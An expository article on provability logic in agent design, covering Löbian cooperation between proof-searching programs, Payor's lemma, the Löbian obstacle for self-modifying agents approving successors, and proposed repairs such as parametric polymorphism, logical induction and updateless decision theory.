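Löb's proof takes only a few lines and uses a sentence that refers to its own provability. This avoids the regress that people usually expect, in which the first program must prove that the second proves that the first proves something, and so on, which no finite proof could contain.

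Critch and colleagues conjectured that when DUPOC(k) meets CUPOD(k) for large k, DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates. Symmetry alone doesn't prove this, because a full proof has to show that one search fails without letting the other program prove this failure. The versions with unlimited searches, FairBot and its mirror image, are both modal agents, so the method of levels applies. FairBot cooperates at level 0 and defects from level 1 upwards, while its mirror image does the opposite, which agrees with the conjecture. Neither program finds a proof, so each makes its default move, and FairBot gets 3 while its opponent gets 0.

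### Searches of limited length

With a limit on proof length, CUPOD and DUPOC are ordinary programs that always halt, and their behaviour depends on the limit. CUPOD(10) cooperates with DefectBot because no proof that DefectBot defects fits into ten characters, while CUPOD(10⁹) finds such a proof and defects.

Löb's theorem doesn't apply directly to these programs, because it says only that a proof exists and not how long it is. Critch's parametric bounded Löb theorem fills this gap. Write □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters". Let p[k] be a statement about the number k, and let f be an increasing computable function. As Critch and colleagues state the theorem, if the proof system proves that

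□_f(k) p[k] → p[k] for all k above some number k₁,

then there is a number k₂ such that the system proves p[k] for all k above k₂.

To apply the theorem to DUPOC, let p[k] be "DUPOC(k) cooperates with its own copy", and let f(k) = k. The condition is then that DUPOC(k) cooperates if there is a proof of at most k characters that it does, which is true by definition. So DUPOC(k) cooperates with its own copy for every sufficiently large k.

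The theorem requires the function f, which sets the length limit, to grow at least in proportion to the logarithm of k, which is roughly the number of digits needed to write k down. Critch and colleagues also assume that the time needed to expand and check a proof in the proof system grows only in proportion to the proof's length.

Levine reports that the published proof of the theorem had a gap. In 2026 the AI model GPT 5.6 Sol found the gap while checking a list of open problems, and proposed a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues have since proved a version of the theorem in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs. According to Levine, they also formalised proof-based open-source game theory more generally and built an automated pipeline that writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs.

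Their version of Critch's theorem uses a proof calculus made for the purpose. As of September 2026, Levine lists extending the result to a specific proof system, with a specific way of coding formulas, as an open problem. This requires proving that the system meets the theorem's condition of internal domination. The repaired argument could then give an explicit limit above which two copies of DUPOC cooperate.

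The theorem shows only that some sufficient limit exists, so the limit might be far too large to use. Levine therefore asks, more generally, how long the shortest proof of P can be, given a proof of □P → P with k symbols. With a polynomial bound that has explicit constants, a programmer would know how much proof length to allow. Levine also suggests starting with small experiments to find the lowest limit at which two given programs cooperate, then checking whether this limit grows polynomially with the length of the programs' descriptions.

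It is also unclear how far the limited versions extend beyond FairBot. Barasz and colleagues state that all of their theorems hold for programs with limited searches if the limits are chosen well, but in 2022 Critch and colleagues considered it promising but unsettled whether existing results in logic cover every modal agent. They did extend DUPOC to random moves, with a version that cooperates with probability q if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. For large k and q of at least 0.5, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 0.8 when q is 0.9.

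DUPOC is also slow. It checks all texts in alphabetical order, so its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof it needs. Critch and colleagues reply that the order doesn't matter to the theorem. If both programs try the proof of their mutual cooperation first, they finish almost at once. This works when the programmers know in advance which proof to try, but programs written independently would need a good general method of finding proofs.

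Caspar Oesterheld proposed programs that avoid proofs by simulating their opponents. In a simple version, a program cooperates outright with a small probability and otherwise runs its opponent's code and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each nested simulation has a small chance of being the last, so the process ends with probability 1. The drawback is that the program occasionally cooperates with a defector. According to Levine, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer characterised the equilibria that simulation-based programs can reach, and supporters consider the approach more robust and easier to understand than Löbian cooperation.

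### Payor's lemma

James Payor objects to Löbian cooperation for a different reason. On a personal website, Payor calls it an unsatisfying model of how players choose. FairBot cooperates once it has a proof that its opponent will cooperate, but it never checks what would happen if it cooperated itself. Payor wanted a program that cooperates when it can prove that, if it cooperated, its opponent would too.

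Critch and colleagues had already studied one such program, CIMCIC, which cooperates if it finds a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. For large k it cooperates with its own copy and with DUPOC, but their proof of this relies on the bounded Löb theorem. Payor found a lemma that supports a similar kind of cooperation without Löb's theorem:

If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

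Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023) gives a six-line proof:

1. x → (□x → x). This is a tautology.
2. □x → □(□x → x). This follows from line 1 by the checking and chaining rules.
3. □(□x → x) → x. This is the hypothesis of the lemma.
4. □x → x. This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x). PA has proved line 4, so the checking rule applies.
6. x. This follows from lines 3 and 5.

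Critch counts about 18 lines in a cooperation proof that starts by proving Löb's theorem. Payor's lemma also needs no auxiliary self-referential sentence and doesn't use internal checking, the rule that PA proves □P → □□P.

Critch used Payor's lemma to design agents for groups. Take three agents, each with its own proof system that extends PA, and let E be the sentence that all three cooperate. Write □E for "all three systems prove E". Each agent cooperates if its own system proves □E → E, the statement that if all three systems prove E, then E is true. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* describes □x → x as a statement of the group's trustworthiness, because a group that verifies its own cooperation might still fail to cooperate. If all three systems prove □E → E, all three agents cooperate, so □(□E → E) → E holds, and E is provable by the lemma.

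For two players, the corresponding agent cooperates if it can prove that its own provable cooperation would imply the opponent's. Let A mean that the agent cooperates and B that its opponent does. The agent then satisfies A ↔ □(□A → B). In PA this agent turns out to be FairBot, as commenters on *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* worked out:

1. A → □A. A is equivalent to a boxed sentence, and by internal checking, a provable sentence is provably provable.
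2. A → (□□A → □B). This follows from the agent's definition by chaining.
3. A → □B. By line 1 and internal checking, A also implies □□A, which line 2 requires.
4. □B → A. If B is provable, then so is □A → B, and the agent cooperates.

Lines 3 and 4 give A ↔ □B, which is FairBot's definition. The new agent is therefore unexploitable under the same assumption, and it also cooperates with CooperateBot. Payor later added a note to *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* conceding that the new agents might be closer to Löb's theorem than they first seemed. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* recommended the new definition in March 2026 because it makes the cooperation proof easier to follow. *My "Payorian FairBot" was just the original FairBot* followed in July, by the same author.

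The lemma may still be useful where the box means something other than provability in PA. Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) considers agents that reason with probabilities. In PA, Löb's theorem makes □(□P → P) equivalent to □P, so PA can prove that its proofs of P are reliable only if it proves P. This equivalence doesn't carry over to probabilities, since we can be confident that our estimate for a claim is accurate while giving the claim a low probability. Payor's lemma relies on fewer rules than Löb's theorem, so it may generalise better, although Demski did not find a general decision procedure based on it.

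A reader of Critch's post objected to the rule these agents follow. The sentence □E → E is true if □E is false, so an agent that proved that no proof of mutual cooperation exists would also have proved □E → E, and would therefore cooperate. The reader called this self-destructive and asked why any agent would adopt such a rule.

Payor replied that PA can never prove that a sentence has no proof, so this is never the reason the agent cooperates. He conceded that the construction may work only because two oddities cancel out, but he considered the underlying idea of cooperating if doing so leads to a good outcome sound. With two players, the agent is equivalent to FairBot, so it cooperates only if its opponent provably does, which supports Payor's reply.

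The reply does not directly apply to limited searches, because PA can prove that a sentence has no proof up to a given length. Payor suggested an agent that tries longer and longer searches. At each length i, it looks for a proof that the opponent would cooperate if the agent's own cooperation had a proof of length i + C. The constant C allows for the extra steps needed to turn a proof about the opponent into a proof about the agent.

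## Why an agent that demands proof of safety rejects its own copy

FairBot cooperates with its copy because PA can prove a single sentence about the copy's move. Program 3 in the successor problem also acts on proofs, but it requires PA to prove much more about its copy. It accepts Y if and only if PA proves that Y is a winner, and whether the copy is a winner depends on every program the copy would accept. PA cannot prove that the copy is a winner, so Program 3 rejects it, although both are winners. Researchers call the general form of this problem the Löbian obstacle.

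### The proof that Program 3 rejects itself

W(Y) means "Y is a winner". Program 3 accepts Y exactly when □W(Y) is true. If PA is sound, Program 3 accepts only winners, so it wins.

PA cannot prove its own soundness, but it might still have some other proof that Program 3 wins. Slepnev's post, *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem*, attributes the rejection to "Goedelian reasons" without giving the derivation, which is short. Suppose Program 3 accepts its copy. Then PA proves each of the following lines:

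1. W(Program 3). Program 3 accepts a program only if PA proves that it wins.
2. □W(Y) → W(Y), for every Y. Program 3 accepts Y whenever □W(Y) holds, and a winner accepts only winners.
3. ¬W(N), where N is a program that always refuses chocolate.
4. ¬□W(N). This follows from lines 2 and 3.
5. Con. PA proves ¬□P → Con for every sentence P.

If PA is consistent, it does not prove Con, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. It therefore doesn't prove line 1 either, so Program 3 rejects its copy. Löb's theorem gives the same result directly from line 2, because if PA proved that line, it would also prove that every program is a winner, including N.

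Löb's theorem helps FairBot and hurts Program 3 because the two programs depend on proofs of different sentences. The sentence "FairBot cooperates with its copy" is equivalent to the claim that this sentence is provable, so Löb's theorem supplies a proof. "Program 3 is a winner" is equivalent to the claim that every program PA proves to be a winner really is one. To prove that, PA would have to prove that if it proves N to be a winner, then N is one.

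Line 2 uses only the fact that Program 3 accepts every provable winner, so Program 3 also rejects any other program that PA can prove does the same, however it is written. It still accepts Program 2 and many other kinds of successor.

### Trust that runs out

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the general problem in a 2013 draft, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent A builds an agent B to pursue a goal G. Both take an action b only after proving, in the same theory L, that b achieves G. A doesn't know in advance what B will do, since otherwise it could do the work itself. To approve B, A therefore has to prove in L that any action for which B finds a proof will in fact achieve G:

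□(b achieves G) → b achieves G, for every action b that B might take.

By Löb's theorem, L proves this only if it already proves that each of these actions achieves G. B's proof search would then be unnecessary, because any of the actions would achieve G. The same problem arises when B is A at a later time, so an agent of this kind can't approve its own future reasoning.

A can approve B if B uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be PA, and build each theory Tₙ₊₁ by adding to Tₙ the following axiom for each formula φ(x):

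For every number x, if Tₙ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

The added axioms state that Tₙ is sound. A version of Program 3 that searches for proofs in T₅ therefore accepts the version that uses T₄, which accepts the version that uses T₃, and so on down to the version that uses T₀, which is Program 3 itself and accepts none of them. All six versions win if PA is sound, but starting from the T₅ version, control can pass only five times in this way.

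We can let an agent start beyond all the finite stages by numbering the stages with ordinals, the numbers set theorists use to count past infinity. An agent at the first infinite stage can choose a successor at any finite stage, so it can make the chain of successors as long as it likes. But every descending sequence of ordinals is finite, so the chain still ends.

The obstacle applies only to successors that act on whatever the parent's own theory proves. PA can still fully certify Program 2, and T₁ can fully certify Program 3. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the obstacle too broadly, as ruling out full certification of a successor, and settles for approximate trust over a limited period.

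It also differs from the limit that Rice's theorem places on acceptance tests. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no test that always halts can accept exactly those successors that improve on the current program. In their example, a program scores 1 if it outputs 1 on input 0, and 0 otherwise. Given any such test, they build a candidate that runs the test on itself, outputs 0 if the test accepts it, and outputs 1 if the test rejects it. If the current program scores 0, the test either accepts a candidate that is no improvement or rejects one that is.

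Moser and colleagues checked their main theorems in Lean 4. Their result also covers random tests that err with probability at most one third, because a program could make such a test exact by simulating every possible sequence of coin flips and following the majority. If evaluation time and the number of candidates are limited, a program can try every candidate. But this identifies improvements only on the time-limited score, and the researchers construct a chain of updates that raises this score at every step while the true score falls.

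A test that sometimes rejects good candidates escapes these limits and could still accept its own copy. The Löbian obstacle rules this out for Program 3 even though Program 3 has an oracle. A repair should therefore meet four requirements:

- **The same theory.** The successor should be able to reason in a theory as strong as its parent's, so that trust doesn't run out.
- **No false axioms.** The agent's theory should be sound.
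- **Unpredicted actions.** The parent should be able to approve a successor without working out each of its actions. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff call this the Vingean principle. As Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) put it in *Understanding Trust*, trust has to come from more abstract reasoning about the successor's properties.
- **The whole goal.** The guarantee should cover what the agent is trying to achieve, with no time limit.

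### Herreshoff's endless descent

Herreshoff found an infinite sequence of theories in which each one proves the next sound. The construction needs a property ψ that PA proves for each natural number separately, but not for all of them at once. A suitable ψ(n) is "n does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZFC". ZFC is the standard theory of sets, in which mathematicians can formalise nearly all of mathematics, and it proves that PA is sound. PA can check any single number, but proving ψ for all numbers would mean proving that ZFC is consistent, which PA can't do.

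Let each theory Tₙ now consist of PA and the following axiom for each formula φ(x):

If ψ(n), then for every number x, if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ(x), then φ(x).

The diagonal lemma ensures that there is a sequence of theories in which each refers to the next. For every n, PA proves ψ(n), so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is sound. The version of Program 3 that uses Tₙ therefore accepts the version that uses Tₙ₊₁.

The condition ψ(n) keeps the theories consistent. To see how, add to ZFC the false axiom that ZFC is inconsistent. By Gödel's second theorem, the result is still consistent if ZFC is. Inside this odd theory we can reason as follows:

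1. Some number codes a contradiction in ZFC. Let c be the smallest.
2. T_c is sound, because ψ(c) is false and its extra axioms therefore require nothing.
3. The theory just before T_c is sound too, because its extra axioms state only that T_c is sound.
4. Working down in the same way, we reach T₀, which is therefore sound and consistent.

If T₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could verify the contradiction by a finite calculation, and the odd theory would be inconsistent too. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ and every other theory in the sequence are as well.

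The drawback is that every theory in the sequence proves a false sentence, that ψ fails for some number. Suppose we added to each Tₙ the true axiom that ψ holds for all numbers. Each extended theory would then prove the next one consistent, and PA could verify this for the whole sequence. A generalisation of Gödel's second theorem rules out such a sequence of consistent theories. The extended theories are therefore inconsistent, so each Tₙ refutes the added axiom. In effect, T₀ proves that the chain of trust ends at some unknown number c, although the chain never ends.

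This matters in the successor problem. A program could accept nobody and say yes to chocolate exactly when its oracle answers that PA proves ZFC inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent and PA is sound, the program refuses chocolate. But T₀ proves that ZFC is inconsistent and that PA can verify this, so it proves that the program says yes to chocolate. The version of Program 3 that uses T₀ therefore accepts this program and loses.

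The false sentence does less harm if the goal is that an ordinary computer program never takes a forbidden action. Any violation would happen at some definite step, so T₀ could prove by calculation that it occurs. Since T₀ is consistent, it couldn't also prove that no violation occurs. For such goals, it is enough that each theory proves the next one consistent, and Benja Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories that do this with only true axioms. Goals that require something to eventually happen are still a problem, as the procrastination paradox illustrates.

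### Fallenstein's parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein also proposed a method that lets parent and child use the same theory. In programming, parametric polymorphism means writing code once so that it works for many types of data. Fallenstein's theory T_κ likewise works for every value of a constant κ, which stands for some natural number that the axioms leave open. The theory consists of PA and the following axiom for each formula φ(x, κ):

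If κ > 0, then for every number x, if T_κ proves φ(x, κ), then φ(x, κ − 1).

T_κ therefore proves only a slightly weaker version of its own soundness. From the fact that a statement is provable in T_κ, it can derive that statement only with κ lowered by one.

Induction on the value of κ shows that T_κ is sound for every value if PA is sound:

1. If κ is 0, the condition κ > 0 fails, so the new axioms are true. Everything T_κ proves is then true when κ is 0.
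2. Suppose that everything T_κ proves is true when κ is n. If κ is n + 1, the new axioms state that everything T_κ proves is true when we replace κ by n, which is what we supposed. The axioms are therefore true, and so is everything T_κ proves.

An agent that uses T_κ looks for proofs that an action is "safe for κ steps". We can apply this to the successor problem by changing Program 3 so that it accepts Y if and only if T_κ proves that Y can't lose in κ or fewer steps. T_κ proves that the new program X meets this condition:

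1. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove.
2. If κ is at least 1, X doesn't lose in one step, because it says yes to chocolate.
3. If X accepts Z, then T_κ proves that Z can't lose in κ or fewer steps. By the axiom, Z can't lose in κ − 1 or fewer steps.
4. X can lose only one step later than a program it accepts, so X can't lose in κ or fewer steps.

X therefore accepts itself. It also wins if PA is sound, because T_κ is right for every value of κ, so a program that X accepts can't lose in any number of steps. The oracle for PA is strong enough to run this test, because X can ask it whether PA proves that T_κ has the required proof.

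Parametric polymorphism thus satisfies the first three requirements, but it restricts the agent's goals. T_κ doesn't even prove that κ is greater than 0, because everything it proves must also hold when κ is 0. For the same reason, it proves no sentence of ordinary arithmetic that PA doesn't prove. We can see from outside that X's successors are safe forever, but X proves only that they are safe for κ steps and has no information about the size of κ.

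This is enough if the agent can divide its goal into separate time steps and check that each is safe. It doesn't work for a goal such as pressing a button at some point in the future, since the agent can't show that κ steps are enough. An agent that compares plans by their total value has a similar problem, because it would count only the value from the first κ steps and couldn't derive any useful estimate without knowing κ.

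Slepnev was unsure whether his own step-by-step test, Program 5, is related to Fallenstein's method. Both replace "never loses" with a claim about a number of steps.

### The objection that trust does not require proof

*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* rejects the assumption, shared by both repairs, that an agent should prove its successor's reasoning sound. It argues that a logic consists only of symbols and rules for manipulating them, so whether its conclusions are true depends on how the agent maps the symbols onto its environment. The logic can't guarantee that this mapping is right. For example, a chess program that leaves out castling may draw false conclusions even if every inference follows its rules.

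On this view, every agent that acts on its reasoning already relies on an unproved belief that the reasoning is sound. If agent A believes that proofs in L are sound, it can trust such a proof from any source, including agent B. The post concludes that the obstacle disappears once A no longer has to prove this belief within L.

A commenter replied that this only moves the problem. The agent's full system, L′, consists of L and the belief that L is sound. The agent can now trust agents that use L, but not agents that use L′, including its own copies. Adding "L is sound" to L is harmless if L is sound, but adding "L, together with this very belief, is sound" would make the system inconsistent.

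The post's author answered that A doesn't need to trust B's additional beliefs, because B acts only on proofs in L. This is true, but it means B isn't a successor like A. If A may act on its belief that L is sound while B may act only on proofs in L, B is weaker than A. If A may also act only on proofs in L, its additional belief doesn't allow it to build B.

If Program 3 still demands a proof in PA, it rejects its copy, whatever else it believes. If we let it use the soundness of PA as a premise, it becomes the version that uses T₁, which accepts Program 3 but rejects its own copy. The objection is right that nobody should expect a proof of soundness from first principles, but it doesn't provide a different acceptance test.

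The post also suggests that an agent should be less than fully certain of its own soundness and revise that belief when its conclusions turn out to be false. This idea relies less on proof and more on probability.

### Trusting one's future beliefs

Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that assigns probabilities could therefore trust its future reasoning without running into the same obstacle. It would need a way to assign probabilities to mathematical sentences that it hasn't yet proved or refuted.

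Logical induction is such a method. A logical inductor treats its probabilities as prices for bets and revises them day by day as it finds more proofs. By definition, no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits by betting at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

This condition makes the inductor learn to trust its future beliefs. If its current estimate of a quantity regularly differed from the estimate it expected to make next month, a trader could profit from the difference, so the two agree in the limit. The inductor also learns an approximate counterpart of □P → P. If it assumes that its later self will assign P a probability of at least p, it assigns P a probability of about p or more today.

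The approximation matters because exact trust would fail for self-referential sentences such as "tomorrow's probability for this sentence will be below one half". This sentence is false if tomorrow's probability is clearly above one half and true if it is clearly below. A logical inductor learns to assign it a probability so close to one half that no fast trader can profit from knowing which side it will fall on, and trust within a small margin still holds.

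Tiling requires more than this, because an agent also has to trust its future actions. Under suitable assumptions, an agent that uses logical induction eventually expects its own choices over a fixed number of steps to be at least as good as any sequence of actions that a fast program could list in advance. This result doesn't cover alternative programs whose actions depend on the inductor's future estimates, which include many of the successors the agent might want to consider.

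A more general result faces several difficulties. An agent gets no feedback about actions it never takes, and rewriting its own code may be one of them. If it forgets something, its later self may choose an action that its present self knows is bad. The proof also extends trust one step at a time and needs the agent's estimates to be accurate after every possible sequence of earlier actions. Even two possible actions per step give 2ᶜ sequences over c steps, so the agent may not learn fast enough to trust itself over a growing period.

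The proof in *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* assumes that the agent trusts its future estimates even given some further condition, which the post says is false in general. Suppose you will estimate tomorrow that a hidden coin has a one-half chance of showing heads. Given that the coin shows heads, you shouldn't adopt tomorrow's estimate, because you still won't have seen the coin by then. The assumption becomes plausible if the later self is guaranteed to know whether the condition holds, but the post leaves open whether logical inductors meet this guarantee in the limit.

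### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport study agents that maximise expected utility instead of searching for proofs. They say that an agent trusts another agent, such as its own later self, if it does not prefer to modify that agent when given the chance. They apply this definition to updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent chooses the action it would have wanted to commit to before making any observations.

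Suppose a perfect predictor flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. Once the agent has seen heads, paying only loses money, but before the flip, a policy of paying is worth $45 on average. An agent that would refuse after seeing heads therefore has a reason to modify itself in advance so that it pays. A UDT agent already pays, so it has no such reason to change, which makes UDT a natural candidate for tiling.

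Dai's later version, UDT 1.1, chooses a policy, meaning a response to every possible observation, in a single step. Demski and colleagues prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves self-modification. They assume a fair environment, meaning one where utility depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. Every self-modifying policy then has an equally good counterpart that produces the same behaviour without modification. They find this unsatisfying because one calculation settles everything in advance, so there is no later decision that the agent has to trust.

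The original version, UDT 1.0, chooses its response to each observation o separately:

choose the action a with the highest E(u | my response to o is a).

Here E(u | …) is the expected utility according to the agent's original beliefs. Such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose it must press a red or a green button on each of two occasions, and its memory of the first choice is erased before the second. It gets $10 for two greens, $5 for two reds and nothing for one of each. If it expects to press red on the other occasion, it presses red on this one too. It would then have a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent.

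Demski and colleagues first prove that UDT 1.0 never strictly prefers a self-modifying action, assuming that whenever a complete policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each of the policy's individual responses also looks at least as good. But this comes close to assuming that the agent considers its own decisions good, so they prove a second theorem in which the agent reasons about how it decides.

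The second theorem allows only modifications that change the response to one other observation and don't force further modifications. Suppose that an action m at observation o would force the agent to do x at another observation o′. The proof compares m with ordinary actions at o:

1. Doing m is worth the same as pretending to do m while responding to o′ with x anyway. This is a more detailed fairness assumption.
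2. That can't be worth more than the best pair of responses to o and o′, where the response to o is an ordinary action.
3. The best pair is worth no more than the best ordinary response to o, given that the agent responds to o′ with whatever belongs to the best pair. The authors call this assumption Faith in Joint Argmax.
4. The agent is certain that the response UDT 1.0 selects at o′ is the one that belongs to the best pair. This assumption rules out the failure with the two buttons.
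5. The agent knows that it will follow UDT 1.0 at o′, so being told this doesn't change its estimates. What remains is the value of the best ordinary response to o.

So m is worth no more than some ordinary action. The agent doesn't need to know what it will do at o′, only the rule it will use to decide, which satisfies the Vingean principle. The theorem shows that the agent has no positive reason to modify itself, but not that it will refuse a modification it considers equally good.

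Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches and acknowledge the main weaknesses. Faith in Joint Argmax requires the agent to know, or at least not underestimate, how good its later choice will be before it knows what that choice is. They compare this to knowing the value of your next chess move before you have found it. The proof also uses expectations about the agent's own expectations, which a realistic agent could only approximate.

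Logical induction might supply such approximations, but it doesn't yet support a suitable version of UDT. An updateless agent relies on its original beliefs, and a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary. It is also unclear what counts as an observation when an agent learns something by thinking. The agent's full state of belief could count as the observation, but a sentence describing it is far longer than any the inductor has assigned a probability to so far. A modification by Sam Eisenstat deals with the problem of length, and a tiling theorem is conjectured to be possible under further conditions.

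A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, weakens the assumption behind step 3. If the agent misjudges the value of its later choice by at most ε, the error does not grow in the remaining steps, so a self-modification can look at most ε better than the best ordinary action. The paper then considers an agent that repeatedly faces the same kind of decision and learns from the results. Under further conditions on what it learns, its average preference for self-modification over all rounds approaches zero.

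One of these conditions is that the agent's response to one observation carries no information about its response to another. The paper offers two ways to drop this condition. The agent can settle for the best policy within a restricted class, or it can keep trying every combination of ordinary actions, less and less often. The second method doesn't require the agent to try any irreversible self-modification, because the fairness assumption lets it test an equivalent combination of ordinary actions instead. An agent that decides only once can't use the second method.

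An average that approaches zero is still a weak guarantee for this purpose, because the agent can strongly prefer self-modification in occasional rounds, as long as these become rare enough. If the agent acts on that preference even once, the theorem may no longer describe it. Both papers also limit each modification to a single response, whereas replacing a whole program, as in the successor problem, may change every response.

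Demski nevertheless prefers this approach and has lost interest in the Löbian one. Demski expects the probabilistic theorems to become strong enough while relying on less suspicious-looking solutions, and thinks expected utility better describes how agents act. Demski would also rather establish that a system as a whole has certain safety properties and keeps them than have the agent prove a safety condition for every action. Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter for cooperation between agents, where Payor's lemma might replace Löb's theorem.

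## Accepting a successor that is no worse than oneself

Program 3 rejects its own copy because it accepts a candidate only if PA proves outright that the candidate wins. An agent could instead require only a proof that the candidate is no worse than the agent. This is trivial to prove for an exact copy, but it is hard to find a comparison that doesn't also let in bad candidates.

### Wei Dai's proposal for theorem provers

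Wei Dai suggested a test of this kind on the SL4 mailing list in October 2004, during a discussion of Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine. As Moser and colleagues describe it, this machine may rewrite any part of its own code once it has a proof that the rewrite raises expected utility. The machine misses infinitely many real improvements. If it missed only finitely many, we could take a program that lists all the provable improvements and add the missing ones by hand. The resulting program would list all the real improvements, which no program can do.

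Yudkowsky had pointed to a further problem. Before the machine switches to a new proof verifier, it apparently has to prove that every sentence the new verifier accepts is true, which runs into the Löbian obstacle even if the new verifier is a copy of the old one. Dai replied that the purpose of a new prover is to find proofs faster, not to prove new theorems, so the machine only has to prove the following:

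For every sentence P, the new prover proves P if and only if the current prover does.

If the two provers are identical, this is a tautology. It also doesn't mention whether P is true, so Löb's theorem is no obstacle.

In *Re: A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, Yudkowsky (2004) objected that the machine needs a proof of higher expected utility, and that showing a successor is equivalent and faster doesn't provide one. For example, if a program keeps pressing a button that gives its owner an electric shock, a faster version is worse. The machine would have to assume, without running into Gödel's and Löb's theorems, that its present reasoning works.

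Yudkowsky then sketched a repair that treats the verifier separately. A rewrite of any other part must provably raise expected utility, assuming the verifier is correct. A new verifier only has to reject every proof that the old one would reject. Some parts of the machine, such as the interface between the verifier and the rest, can then never change, so the machine is no longer fully self-modifying. Yudkowsky had not formalised the argument and warned that it might contain a fatal flaw.

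Dai thought this separation unnecessary because, with well-chosen axioms, the only way to prove that a new verifier raises expected utility would be to prove that it accepts the same proofs faster. Yudkowsky had never come across a formal system for expected utility, and in a second message under the same title (2004) he asked which axioms would achieve this.

A later objection is that Dai's test lets the agent copy its theorem prover, but not the decision rule that allowed the copying. To justify copying the prover, the agent has to act on proofs of the form "if my theory is consistent, this action is good". If its theory is PA, it is then relying on what PA+1 proves. A successor with the same rule will also rely on PA+1, which can't prove its own soundness.

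*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) identifies the same difficulty, which is that approving every judgement a second agent might act on is harder than approving a single one. One way to avoid this is to forbid the second agent to act, so that it only helps the first with proofs. Dai's proposal is adequate for such an assistant. In Slepnev's successor problem, however, the candidate takes over the decisions, so a comparison between it and the original agent has to cover its rule for accepting further successors.

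### Program 4 accepts everybody

Slepnev's *Self-modification as a game theory problem* suggests that an agent might as well judge a proposed successor with the code it uses to judge other players. Slepnev's first attempt to apply FairBot's method in this way is Program 4:

- Program 4 says yes to chocolate. It accepts Y if and only if PA proves "if Program 4 is a winner, then Y is a winner".

At first this looks like what we want. Program 4 accepts its own copy, since the sentence is then a tautology, and it accepts every program that PA proves to be a winner. Unfortunately, it also accepts every other program. Let C be the sentence "if Program 4 is a winner, then Y is a winner", for any program Y:

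1. □C → Program 4 accepts Y. This is half of the definition of Program 4.
2. Program 4 accepts Y → C. A winner accepts only winners, so if Program 4 accepts Y and is a winner, Y is a winner too.
3. □C → C. This follows from lines 1 and 2.
4. C. This is Löb's theorem applied to line 3.

PA proves each line, so it proves C, and Program 4 accepts Y. The argument uses no information about Y, so Program 4 also accepts N, the program that always refuses chocolate, and loses in two steps.

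If Program 4 accepts a loser Y, it becomes a loser itself, so the conditional C, "if Program 4 is a winner, then Y is a winner", is true only because its first half is false. Accepting a bad candidate is therefore enough to make the test's condition true. FairBot's cooperation with its copy is self-fulfilling in the same way, but there the statement that comes true is that the other program cooperates, which is what we care about.

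A limit on proof length doesn't help. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) uses the bounded version of Löb's theorem for "potentially self-fulfilling" hypotheses, which are true if the search for their proof succeeds. It also weakens one of the theorem's assumptions by letting the length of a proof that checks another proof grow polynomially, rather than only linearly, with the length of the proof being checked. Suppose that Program 4 looks only at proofs of up to k characters. Lines 1 to 3 still hold for every k, with the limited box in place of the ordinary one. So for each candidate, including N, there is some limit above which Program 4 accepts it.

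*Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) describes a similar hazard for a policy that certifies claims. Such a policy ends up accepting any claim that it can establish would be correct if accepted. The paper describes the risk that somebody could construct a malicious claim that meets this condition. In Program 4, the hazard arises without anyone constructing a malicious candidate, because the definition of a winner ensures that every candidate meets the condition.

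### Program 5 counts the steps

Slepnev's second attempt compares how soon the two programs could lose. Let S(n, Y) mean that Y can't lose in n or fewer steps. S(0, Y) is true of every program, and for every n:

S(n + 1, Y) holds if and only if Y says yes to chocolate and S(n, Z) holds for every program Z that Y accepts.

A program is a winner if S(n, Y) holds for all n. The new program is defined as follows:

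- Program 5 says yes to chocolate. It accepts Y if and only if PA proves that, for all n, if S(n, Program 5) then S(n, Y).

In other words, PA has to prove that Y can't lose in fewer steps than Program 5. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* describes this as not moving towards losing.

If PA is sound, Program 5 wins. The proof is by induction on n:

1. S(1, Program 5) holds because Program 5 says yes to chocolate.
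2. Suppose that S(n, Program 5) holds, and that Program 5 accepts Y. PA then proves that S(n, Program 5) implies S(n, Y). Since PA is sound, S(n, Y) holds.
3. This is so for every Y that Program 5 accepts, so S(n + 1, Program 5) holds.

PA can't carry out this proof, because step 2 relies on PA's soundness. But Program 5 doesn't need PA to prove that it wins. When the candidate is its own copy, the condition is that S(n, Program 5) implies S(n, Program 5), which is a tautology. Program 5 also accepts every program Y that PA proves to be a winner, because PA then proves S(n, Y) for all n without assuming S(n, Program 5).

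To see why Program 5 doesn't accept everybody, we can try to repeat the argument against Program 4. Suppose that Program 5 accepts Y. By the definition of S, we get

S(n + 1, Program 5) → S(n, Y), for all n.

For Löb's theorem we would need

S(n, Program 5) → S(n, Y), for all n.

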